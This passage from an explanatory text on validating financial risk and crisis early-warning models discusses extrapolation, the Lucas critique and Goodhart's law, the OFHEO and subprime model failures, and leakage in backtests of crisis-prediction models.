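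Linear models can also disagree outside their training data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, choosing different representatives each time from groups of variants that nearly always occur together. The models did about equally well on British patients but varied much more on others, and the correlation between their performance rankings on the two groups was only 0.135. People building early warning models face similar choices, because several measures of credit and property prices tend to rise together in a boom.

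A reviewer can ask the developers to retrain the model 20 times, with different seeds or with closely related indicators swapped, and compare the predictions for hypothetical cases outside the training data. If the predicted risk for a case ranges from 5% to 60%, the records don't determine that risk, and the developers shouldn't present any one figure as the model's finding. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models can all be wrong in the same way. Twenty trees trained on the *x*² data would all return about 99 at *x* = 15, where the correct value is 225.

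### Is every new case an extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is of little use when a model has many inputs. They use a common geometric definition, under which a model interpolates only if the new case lies in the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training case. If there is only one input, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. Almost every new case falls outside the hull when there are many inputs, because it is more extreme than the training data in some combination of them.

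If cases are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new case is likely to fall inside the hull only when the training set has more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* cases, which is about 11 trillion for 100 inputs. Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They took the features that a trained network computes from photographs and checked whether test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 10 features, 90% of the test images did, but with 30 features only 1% did. Since such networks recognise images very well, the researchers conclude that extrapolation is no sign that a model will do badly.

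They are right about the geometry, but being outside the hull is a poor measure of the risk of error. If we add 99 columns of random numbers to the *x*² data, nearly every new case falls outside the hull, even at *x* = 5, but a model that ignores the extra columns is as accurate as before. The error also depends on how far outside the data a case is. The ReLU network in the table is wrong by only 0.11 at *x* = 10.1, just outside the range, but by 30 at *x* = 15. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only to a limited extent. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that extrapolation can be stable for certain functions of very many inputs, given limits on how far the new cases go.

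A case can fall inside the convex hull of the training data and still differ from past cases in ways that matter. For example, a bank can resemble past banks on every recorded measure but face new conditions because the government has just withdrawn deposit insurance. Extrapolation is worrying when a case differs from the past in something that affects the outcome, by enough that the effect may have changed. Tools that flag unfamiliar cases can measure how much the inputs differ, but judging whether the difference matters takes some knowledge of banks.

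### Adding knowledge that the data lack

Developers can put such knowledge into the model itself. A weak form is a monotonic constraint, which stops the output from falling as a chosen input rises. In the *x*² example, knowing that the outcome never falls as *x* rises implies that it is at least 100 at 15. The tree already satisfies the constraint and still returns 99, so the constraint rules out some absurd answers but does not ensure a good one. If the developers also know that the curve never becomes less steep, the outcome at 15 must be at least 200, because the slope at 10 is 20.

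These constraints assume that the direction of an effect is known and never reverses. That is safe for some inputs, since more unpaid loans don't make a bank sounder. It is less safe for profits, which usually indicate health but can also come from reckless lending. A constraint based on normal years could then force the model to rate a dangerous bank as low-risk.

A stronger remedy is to specify the form of the relationship. The quadratic formula in the table is exact at 15 because someone chose the right form. Cheng and colleagues used a program that searches for short formulas. It answered every high-outcome question correctly in 72 of the 100 school-problem tables, while TabPFN v2.5 did so in two. But their data had no noise, and a formula always existed. On the harder competition problems, the program got only about 16% of the answers right.

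Developers can also combine a formula with a flexible model. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* proposes fitting a regression first and then fitting a forest to the remaining errors. With a straight line and the tree from the example, this predicts about 150 at 15, which is better than either alone but still far too low. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), the trees set the parameters of a time-series model instead of making the forecast directly, so the forecasts can go beyond past values. *Engression* (2023) relies on a different assumption about how noise enters the data. In its simulations, the predictions usually stayed close to the true values for a short distance outside the training range and then drifted away.

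In finance, some accounting relationships hold at any scale. A bank with capital worth 5% of its assets is insolvent once it loses more than 5% of them, even if no bank in the records ever lost more than 3%. A decision tree trained only on the size of losses could not predict the insolvency, but a model that subtracts losses from capital would. The subtraction assumes that the accounts are accurate, and it does not cover how people react, such as depositors who may run when the loss reaches 2%.

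The developers might also use only variables that help cause the outcome and leave out those that merely accompany it. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients and found that it relied partly on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered, habits that differ between hospitals. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. This approach requires the developers to know the causes and have data on them, and it assumes that the causes will keep working in the same way. It also doesn't determine how the outcome changes with each cause. In the first example, *x* is the only cause of *y*, and three of the four models are still wrong at 15.

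## When the relation between warning signs and outcomes changes

Even a model that uses only the causes of an outcome depends on those causes continuing to have the same effects, and those effects can change when people behave differently. A bank's accounts or a mortgage application may then look just like thousands in the training data but carry a different risk. Comparing the inputs with their past range won't reveal the problem, because they are still within it.

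### How a policy can undo the pattern it relies on

The Phillips curve, which governments once used to trade higher inflation for more jobs, shows how this happens. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

*u* = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that firms and workers expect. Unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. As long as everyone expects 2%, the records follow the line *u* = 7 − 0.5π. An analyst with data on inflation between 0% and 8% would fit this line perfectly and forecast 4% unemployment at 6% inflation. If the government then aims for 6%, unemployment does fall to 4%, but only until people come to expect 6% inflation. After that it returns to 6%, although inflation never left the range of the data.

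In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the general point, now called the Lucas critique, that people's decisions depend on the policy in force, so a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In the example, the 7 in the fitted line equals 6 + 0.5πᵉ, so it changes when government policy changes what people expect. The analyst could not see this in the records because expectations had not varied.

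The economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in 1974. In the version that Danielsson and Uthemann quote, any pattern in past data is likely to break down when someone starts using it to control what people do. Suppose that badly run banks tend to file their accounts late, and a supervisor starts to inspect late filers. A badly run bank can hire a clerk, file on time and go on lending as before. Late filing then no longer identifies badly run banks.

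Danielsson argues in his August 2026 slides that AI makes it easier for firms to game the rules. The microprudential rulebook is public and changes little, so a firm's AI can search for the least costly ways to satisfy it, such as adjusting a portfolio to pass a stress test without reducing its risk. The most damaging gaming may be legal. Stable rules make a supervisor's model easier to train, but they give firms more time to learn how to get round the model.

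As an alternative to the Lucas critique, *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* attributes failed economic forecasts to large, unexpected shifts in the fixed terms of a relationship, and holds that such failures need not discredit a model for policy analysis. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, calls these location shifts. The Lucas critique and the location-shift explanation both fit the Phillips curve example, where the fitted line's constant moves from 7 to 9 when people come to expect 6% inflation. A forecaster can correct for the shift without knowing its cause by adding the latest error, two percentage points, to the next forecast. But a government that uses the corrected line to justify even higher inflation will be disappointed again. The cause of a shift therefore matters more when a model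 guides action than when it only forecasts.

### Risk that comes from other people's reactions

Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish exogenous risk, which statisticians measure from past prices, from endogenous risk, which comes from market participants' reactions to one another. Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin proposed these terms in 2002.

Suppose that many identical funds each hold €100 million of bonds, bought with €10 million of their own capital and €90 million of borrowed money. Their lenders let them hold bonds worth at most ten times their capital. Bond prices then fall by 2%, which cuts each fund's capital to €8 million, so each may now hold only €80 million of bonds and has to sell €18 million. One fund could sell that much without moving the price. But if all the funds sell at once, suppose the price drops by another 1% for every €10 million that each fund sells. The first round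 of sales then lowers the price by 1.8%, which forces a second round, and so on. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 6.4% and each fund has lost about half its capital.

A 2% fall would not have had this effect in years when most funds had capital to spare. A model trained on those years would predict no harm from the next 2% fall, because it lacks information on how close the funds are to their limits and how many are close at the same time.

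Danielsson's slides describe financial firms as pursuing profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other one. Almost all the data on their behavior therefore come from days when they were pursuing profit. Danielsson and Uthemann consider it usually harmless to treat risk as exogenous in microprudential work, where events are frequent and firms' reactions to one another matter little. They think doing so is seriously misleading in work on financial stability. The problem would remain even if participants were faster or better informed, because each would still have a reason to sell before the others.

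### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate the two companies and set their capital requirements using a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to design the test, which came into force in 2002. Prominent economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

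OFHEO used the test to determine whether each company could keep its capital above zero through ten years of bad conditions. As the law required, it looked for the worst regional losses on record and found them among loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. It assumed that house prices would move as they had in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. A statistical model then estimated how many borrowers would default or repay early in each quarter. Its inputs included the age of the loan, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's price) and the probability that the borrower owed more than the home was worth.

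Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed part of the stress test that OFHEO, the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, used to check whether the two companies had enough capital. That part covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. At the end of the first quarter of 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still showed both companies had far more capital than they needed. The government took control of them on 6 September, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

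The researchers first tested how well the model would have done if OFHEO had known future house prices and interest rates exactly. Even then, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, while the actual figure was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. A bad forecast of house prices therefore can't explain the gap.

Loan-to-value ratios on new loans rose only slightly between 2006 and 2007, and credit scores fell modestly, but a high ratio had become a stronger predictor of default. In OFHEO's published model, the weight on loans above 90% of the home's value was 0.233 and the weight on those at or below 60% was −1.150. The difference is 1.383, and e^1.383 is about 4, so the model predicted that the riskier loans were about four times as likely to default. When Frame and colleagues refitted the model to data from 2001 to 2008, the factor was 16.

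They then repeated the stress test with two alternatives to OFHEO's model. One kept the same inputs but re-estimated their weights every quarter from the previous seven years of data. The other also used credit scores, documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. The table shows losses as a share of outstanding loans under OFHEO's own scenario for house prices. By law, the companies had to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed.

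| Model | When estimated losses first exceeded 0.45% | Estimated losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same inputs, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with more inputs | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

Re-estimation alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. Most of the further improvement came from the unemployment figures and the county house prices. OFHEO had used price indices for large regions, which hid how many borrowers in the worst-hit counties owed more than their homes were worth. So part of the apparent change in how borrowers behaved was a change in something the model didn't measure. Frame and colleagues chose the extra inputs with hindsight, but OFHEO could have re-estimated its own model without it.

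The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in the test and by almost 18% in reality. Worse, the test assumed they would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. With the actual path of prices, the model with more inputs showed losses of 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Frame and colleagues criticise the initial rise, but they don't consider the size of the assumed fall a fault in itself, since a test harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saves.

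Even the improved versions gave little warning before 2006, because the test covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. According to the reconstruction, if the same housing bust had come two years earlier, the companies could have survived it with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave future business out because any assumption about it would be speculative. They were right that it would be, but leaving it out also meant assuming that the companies would make no new loans.

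OFHEO had legal and political reasons for not updating the model. The law required that anyone with the data be able to reproduce the test, so the agency published every equation and weight, and it could change them only through formal rulemaking. Congress set OFHEO's budget each year, and the companies had powerful supporters in Congress. Frame and colleagues argue that full publication also let the companies take risks that the model measured poorly. Their evidence shows that the companies had this opportunity, but not that they chose loans to exploit it.

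### Mortgage models and the growth of securitisation

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), a second study of the same period, focuses on lenders' incentives. It examines subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. In a practice called securitisation, lenders sold these loans to investors, who held them in pools. The share of new subprime loans sold this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

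Lenders use hard information about an applicant, such as a credit score, which is easy to pass on and verify. They can also collect soft information, which is difficult to pass on and verify. University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming large expenses as examples. Finding these out takes a loan officer's time. A lender that keeps the loan will pay for that time when the hard information leaves doubt, because it bears the loss if the borrower defaults. But investors can't verify soft information, so they pay the same price for the loan with or without it, and a lender that expects to sell the loan has no reason to collect it.

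Suppose 100 applicants have the same mediocre credit score, and 20 of them would default if given a loan. A careful loan officer might identify 15 of these by asking questions, and reject them. The lender then makes 85 loans, of which 5 default, so a model trained on the records predicts a default rate of about 6% for this score. Once the lender stops asking questions, all 100 applicants get loans and 20% default, even though the score and everything else in the records are the same as before.

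If this is what happened, interest rates should have come to depend more on hard information. Rajan and colleagues found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same low score also became more alike. This fits the loss of soft information better than a deliberate move into riskier lending, because lenders who knew they were taking on a wider range of risks would have charged a wider range of rates.

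The researchers then fitted a logit model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold relatively few loans, and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default, but 13.9% did. The next table gives the average shortfall in percentage points for the two worst years and shows how much newer data and a perfect forecast of house prices would have helped.

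| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model fitted to all earlier years | All earlier years, plus actual later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices explain a good part of the failure on these loans, but they can't explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because national prices were still rising in the two years after those loans were made. The errors were also largest among borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. From 2003 onwards, they were larger for borrowers who had provided few documents about their income and assets. As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to loans with few documents from the first years of the period and predicted defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. The average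 error was close to zero. The average credit score in the sample rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so a reviewer who looked only at scores would have thought the loans were getting safer.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) warns regulators that the actions of market participants may undermine rules that depend on predictive models. For example, a capital requirement based on credit scores rewards lenders for finding borrowers who are riskier than their scores suggest.

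Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main explanation. They took millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016, fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from each of the other years. The models also failed after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. A model fitted to loans from 2009 overpredicted defaults on home purchase loans from 2015 by 42%, even when given the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment. More flexible machine learning models were usually no better.

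Kiefer and Mayock's explanation is that the link between what lenders record and what later makes people default keeps changing. For instance, a borrower who makes a small down payment while expecting prices to rise is in a different position if they fall. The earlier study still explains why the errors were concentrated among borrowers with few documents. Incentives probably made the failure of subprime models worse, but ordinary changes in the economy are enough to make mortgage models unreliable within a few years. This second conclusion makes a reviewer's job harder, because a model can fail even when nobody is gaming it.

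### The pandemic and Silicon Valley Bank

The pandemic suddenly changed behaviour and policy. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% of these banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The paper says banks had to recalibrate both these models and traditional ones, probably because unemployment was rising and lenders were letting mortgage borrowers postpone payments.

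Forbearance changed what a clean payment record meant. Before the pandemic, a borrower with no missed payments was usually in good financial health. During a payment holiday, someone who had lost their job could have the same clean record. A model that relied on missed payments would therefore have rated such borrowers as safe when they were most at risk.

The survey recorded whether performance had suffered but not by how much, so it can't show whether the errors cost the banks anything. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) concludes that banks need to monitor models more continuously than a one-off validation allows. But even with continuous monitoring, a bank whose model predicts default within two years needs up to two years to find out how wrong the model was.

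Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, shows that supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted problems with how the bank handled interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about it until November 2022.

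The bank's own model had also shown that it was taking too much interest rate risk. According to the review, managers responded in 2022 by changing the model's assumption about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank, which reduced the measured risk. Such an assumption can fit years of records and still be wrong, because how long depositors stay depends on whether they think others will stay. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so their owners had good reason to leave first. The warning signs were familiar, but the run was unusually fast and supervisors had been moving at their usual pace.

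### Are financial crises unique?

Danielsson and Uthemann hold that crises share general causes but differ in the details that policy has to act on. They call it almost axiomatic that a crisis surprises the authorities, since they would otherwise have prevented it. Danielsson's slides add that instability emerges where supervisors are not looking, and that this would happen even if they had all the data.

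Other economists have found signals that recur over long periods. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They identified times when business credit and share prices had both grown unusually fast over the previous three years, or when household credit and house prices had. A crisis began within the next three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor asset prices had grown fast.

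For *Failing Banks*, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner studied individual banks instead of whole countries, using the accounts of most American commercial banks since the 1860s, including thousands that failed. Before failing, banks typically had growing losses, weaker capital and more reliance on expensive funding. Simple ratios from published accounts predicted failure well, both before and after federal deposit insurance was introduced. Laws, technology and the banks' business changed enormously over this period, so the result is good evidence that some relationships between warning signs and outcomes survive such changes.

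These findings conflict with the claim that authorities can't see crises coming, but much less with the claim that they can't predict the details. An authority that sees a boom in household credit can tell that the danger of a crisis has risen about sixfold, but not which lender will fail first, what will set off the panic or in which of the next three years it will happen. Most such booms aren't followed by a crisis within those three years. Likewise, a bank's accounts can show that it is weak without showing when its depositors will notice.

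How much the missing details matter depends on what the authority wants to do. To make all banks hold more capital, it needs only a good estimate of the danger. To restrict a particular product, it needs to know which one is causing the damage, and hardly anyone knew that before 2008. At a rescue meeting, it needs to know who owes what to whom that night, and a record of past booms is little help with that.

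A crisis can happen even when authorities foresee it, because they may be unwilling to slow a popular boom. The argument that crises must be surprises therefore goes too far, since it holds only if authorities act on whatever they foresee. Supervisors had documented Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses for years, and Danielsson himself lists a lack of political will among the basic causes of crises.

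The argument is partly right, however, and this affects how to judge a warning model. If an authority starts to act on the credit signal and prevents half of the crises that would have followed, 20 out of 100 booms will end in crisis instead of 40. A validator who compares warnings with outcomes would conclude that the signal had become half as informative, even though the authority was using it to prevent crises. The validator therefore needs a record of what the authority did after each warning. Lenders may respond too. If faster credit growth leads to higher capital requirements for banks, some lending will probably move to firms whose loans the authority does not count, and the measured boom will look smaller than the real one.

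### Checking whether the relation has changed, or could

A reviewer can begin by having the developers fit the model separately to different periods and compare the weights. The comparison should use odds rather than percentage-point gaps in risk, because those gaps shrink when defaults become rare, even if nothing else has changed. Kiefer and Mayock report one such gap, finding that purchase borrowers with no down payment in 2007 were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who had borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. If a sign multiplies the odds of default by four, it raises a risk of 5% to about 17%, but a risk of 0.5% to only about 2%. The gap falls from 12 percentage points to 1.5, although the weight in a logit model is the same. A change in the weight itself, like the one from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16 in the OFHEO case, is better evidence that the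 relation has changed.

A test for a structural break asks whether such a difference is larger than chance would produce. The developers fit the model once to the whole record and once to each of two periods. For a logit model, they then calculate

2(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the single fit, a measure of how well it matches the data, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are those of the separate fits. With ten indicators and a constant, and enough independent cases, the result exceeds 19.7 only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. This holds if the reviewer chose the dividing date beforehand, for instance because an accounting standard or a law changed then. Someone who tries every possible date and keeps the most striking one needs a stricter threshold.

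A break test can detect quite small changes in data on millions of mortgages, but it can miss enormous ones in the record of banking crises because there are so few of them. Suppose that the record contains 22 crises, 11 in each half, and that a warning sign appears in 20% of quiet years in both halves. The sign came before 6 of the 11 crises in the first half and 9 of the 11 in the second. It therefore multiplied the odds of a crisis by 4.8 in the first half and by 18 in the second, almost as large a change as in the OFHEO case. But the evidence for this change is a difference of three crises, which could easily be chance. Passing a break test is therefore very weak evidence that the relation between a crisis model's warning signs and crises has stayed the same.

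If the weights do change, the developers can re-estimate the model regularly, which OFHEO failed to do, or train it on a mix of good and bad years. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix generally made their logit models more stable. The authority should also decide in advance who may change the model and how quickly, so that a correction doesn't take several years of rulemaking.

All these tests check for changes that have already happened. If the model itself will cause the change, the data can't show it yet, so the reviewer has to ask who would gain by behaving differently once they know how the model works. In the earlier example of an authority that ranks 120 banks for inspection, the reviewer could ask this about each input in turn.

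| Warning sign | A cheap way for a bank to improve it | What happens to the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Late filing | Hire a clerk | Nothing |
| Loans in arrears | Lend struggling borrowers the money for their payments | It usually grows |
| Low capital relative to assets | Sell assets before the reporting date and buy them back afterwards | Nothing |
| Falling local property prices | None | Nothing |

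An input that firms can easily improve without becoming safer will probably stop being useful once they know the model uses it. The developers can drop it or replace it with something harder to adjust, such as a bank's average capital over the quarter instead of its capital on the last day. Keeping the model secret would slow the gaming, but it would also stop outsiders from finding mistakes, and banks could still learn a lot about the model from which banks the inspectors visit.

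The authority can also choose a few of its 30 annual visits at random. If the model still works, inspectors should find fewer problems at the banks it rates as safe than at those it rates as risky. Serious findings are too rare to test this quickly. At the past rate of 20 in 300 inspections, five random visits a year would produce about one every three years. Inspectors should therefore also record smaller faults, such as loans renewed to keep them out of arrears. These would show sooner if banks had learned to look safe.

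## Testing a model on crises it has not seen

An authority that inspects a small random sample of banks can find out within a few years whether its inspection model still works. With a model of financial crises, it may have to wait decades. The usual substitute is to rebuild the model using only what people knew at some date before a past crisis, and see whether it gives a warning. This test is easy to get wrong because information about what happened later can enter the model in several ways.

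### Rebuilding a forecast from 2006

Suppose a model warns of crises 5 to 12 quarters ahead, and a reviewer wants its forecast for the United Kingdom as of the first quarter of 2006. The inputs should include only figures available by then. In *Toward robust early-warning models*, Holopainen and Sarlin (2015) allow for publication delays by using market data that are one quarter old and accounting data that are two quarters old. Many models also use the gap between credit and its long-run trend. If lending later collapses, fitting the trend to the whole record lowers its 2006 value and makes 2006 look more like a boom than it did at the time. The reviewer should therefore calculate each trend using only figures available at the forecast date.

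Statistical agencies also revise their figures, and the original versions are often hard to find. In *Answering the Queen* (2021), Fouliard, Howell and Rey ran part of their study on unrevised figures for France and the United Kingdom. This cut the number of variables from 244 to 122 and removed most of the data on credit, debt and property, which are especially important for predicting crises.

The next step is to delete from the training data any row for a quarter whose outcome nobody knew at the forecast date. The British crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, so today's database labels the first quarter of 2005 as pre-crisis. If that row stays in, the model learns that the British economy of 2005 looked like the run-up to a crisis. It then appears to predict the crisis from 2006 figures that are nearly the same. Beutel and colleagues avoid this by training the model for the first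 quarter of 2006 on rows up to the first quarter of 2003. They keep a later row only if a crisis had already made its outcome known.

Developers should also use only earlier data to choose a model's settings, such as how many branches a decision tree may have. Beutel and colleagues took the data from before mid-2005, repeatedly withheld a block of twelve quarters for all countries at once, and kept the settings that best predicted the withheld blocks. They did not use those scores to judge the models. They cite Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, who found in work on civil wars that using the same cross-validation to choose settings and to report performance can seriously exaggerate how well a model does.

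Developers also need to set the warning threshold using forecasts for earlier blocks that the model did not train on. Suppose they use the training data instead, and a flexible model has nearly memorised it, giving past quiet quarters a risk of 1% and past pre-crisis quarters a risk of 80%. A threshold of 40% separates the two groups perfectly. But if the model gives new quiet quarters 5% and new pre-crisis quarters 15%, it will never give a warning, even though it ranks every case correctly.

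The reviewer then fits the model, records its forecast, moves forward one quarter and repeats the procedure. The reviewer should score the forecasts only after recording the last one. If the developers change the model after seeing the scores, the test period has become training data and they need other crises for a new test.

### What can leak into a test

A recursive test never tests the model on crises before its starting date, which is a serious loss when there are only 22. Cross-validation tests the model on all of them, because each part of the data is used in turn as the test set. Its reliability depends on which data the researchers withhold together.

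The simplest test is to withhold random rows of data. If researchers divide quarterly data into ten random groups, about 99% of withheld quarters will have the same country's previous or next quarter in the training data. Holopainen and Sarlin used ten such groups to compare twelve methods. The best performer, nearest neighbours, predicted each case from the two most similar cases in the training data. It missed only 4 of 93 pre-crisis quarters, but for most of the 93, the most similar cases were probably other quarters of the same boom. Holopainen and Sarlin warn that such dependence can make flexible methods look better than they are, so they added a recursive test.

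Bluwstein and colleagues measured how much the grouping matters, using annual data and their best model. The table gives its AUC.

| Rows that always stay together | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| The two years before the same crisis | 0.87 |
| All countries in the same year | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.77 |

Under the strictest grouping, the model's score falls from 0.91 to 0.77, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. Most of the drop comes from the global financial crisis, which began in 2008 in 15 of the 17 countries. A model trained without any of those cases hasn't learned how much global credit growth can matter. An authority is in the same position before a new kind of crisis, so 0.77 is a better guide to how the model would perform then.

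Another experiment in the same paper shows how a model can score well without learning any economics. Bluwstein and colleagues shuffled the yearly figures for global credit growth, so that each year had another year's value, still the same for every country. A model given only this number reached an AUC of 0.82. It had learned to recognise the crisis years because the training data included some countries' rows for those years. The researchers avoided this by calculating global credit growth for each country from all the others, so that the figure differs slightly between countries. On its own, the corrected variable had an AUC of only 0.58. A model can identify the year in the same way from any indicator that has the same value in every country, such as the oil price.

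Withholding one country doesn't remove this leak. If the reviewer withholds Ireland, the model can still learn what 2006 looked like from Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands. To withhold a crisis, the reviewer has to remove every country's data for the years around it from the training set, with a margin on both sides because each label depends on the following three years.

| What the reviewer withholds | What can still leak in | What a good score is evidence of |
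|---|---|---|
| Random quarters | Neighbouring quarters, and other countries in the same quarter | The model can fill gaps in a known history |
| One country | The same crisis elsewhere, and later crises | Lessons carry over to another country |
| One whole crisis, in all countries | Later crises | Crises share warning signs |
| Everything after the forecast date | Revised figures, and choices made with hindsight | The authority could have had the warning in time |

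Hindsight is the hardest form of data leakage to prevent. Beutel and colleagues chose their indicators on economic grounds instead of searching for the best-scoring ones, but they chose them in 2018, when the causes of the 2008 crisis were well known. The problem is worse with a language model whose training data includes accounts of the test period.

### When a near-perfect fit is worthless

Beutel and colleagues ran their recursive test on five methods, covering the third quarter of 2005 to the last quarter of 2016. The next table gives each method's relative usefulness (1 is perfect, 0 is useless) when using all ten indicators.

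| Method | On the data used for fitting | In the recursive test |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.955 | −0.062 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 |

Of the five methods, logit fitted the past worst but gave the best forecasts. The random forest fitted the past almost perfectly but was useless for forecasting. Using fewer indicators did not solve this problem. With only the current account, the exchange rate and the oil price, the forest scored 1.000 on the data used for fitting and 0.117 in the test. Logit lost its advantage when the indicators were poor. With four general economic indicators, such as growth and inflation, all five methods scored below zero.

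A near-perfect fit to past data should have been a warning. Beutel and colleagues imagine that half of all cases have an 80% chance of a crisis and the other half have a 20% chance. Someone who knew these probabilities and warned only in the high-risk cases would still miss 20% of crises and have a false alarm rate of 20%, for a usefulness of 0.6. A model that scored higher on past data would also have fitted random variation in that data. Beutel and colleagues also cite a simulated economy in which forecasts based on the true probabilities still missed about a third of crises.

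The result held when the researchers gave missed crises slightly more weight, and largely held when they measured the indicators as growth rates or took crisis dates from another database. With growth rates, nearest neighbours beat logit when both used only credit and asset prices, but logit with all ten indicators still had the highest usefulness of any model.

All these checks share a weakness: eight of the nine crises in the test period belong to the 2007–09 cluster, and the ninth was Italy's in 2011. The test therefore comes close to comparing the methods on a single event. The published 90% bands, from 0.48 to 0.73 for logit and from −0.13 to 0.12 for the forest, do not show how the ranking might change in a different crisis, because the researchers obtained them by resampling the training data while keeping the test period fixed.

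Beutel and colleagues also reversed the test, fitting the logit model to the data from mid-2005 onwards and using it to predict the earlier crises. It missed 35% of the pre-crisis quarters, gave false alarms in 38% of the quiet ones and had a usefulness of 0.27. The 2007–09 crises therefore contain some information about earlier ones. The test was harsh, however, because the model had to predict 83% of the rows from the other 17%.

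### Why other studies favour machine learning

Bluwstein and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their longer annual record, which lists 90 crises between 1870 and 2016 before exclusions. Their best method, extremely randomised trees, resembles a random forest but draws candidate cut points at random, so the averaged prediction changes more smoothly. When they set each model's threshold to catch 80% of pre-crisis years, the false alarm rate was 31% for logit and 18% for the trees, or about 150 fewer false alarms for the trees over the 1,154 quiet years in the data.

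These figures come from cross-validation that kept the two years before each crisis in the same fold but could split countries from the same year across folds. The researchers also tested forecasts by training each model on data up to two years before the forecast.

| Method | AUC in cross-validation | AUC of forecasts, 1946–2003 | AUC of forecasts, 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.870 |
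| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.735 | 0.846 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.700 | 0.911 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.872 |
| Logit | 0.822 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Decision tree | 0.759 | 0.727 | 0.867 |

A different method ranks first in each column, and none of the differences between the forecasts is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the later period, which is nearly the same as the one Beutel and colleagues use, logit does about as well as the trees, and its AUC of 0.867 is close to the 0.852 they report. The two studies therefore have similar results for logit in the financial crisis but different results for the flexible methods.

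Test design explains part of the disagreement. The trees' advantage over logit is clearest when the training data include other countries' experience of the same year. But Bluwstein and colleagues found that the trees led logit by at least 0.04 in AUC in all four versions of cross-validation, including those with stricter grouping. The choice of measure may also contribute. Usefulness depends on the threshold, which AUC ignores, and a threshold set on data the model has nearly memorised can give a low usefulness score to a model that ranks cases fairly well. But Beutel and colleagues' forest was significantly worse than logit by AUC too.

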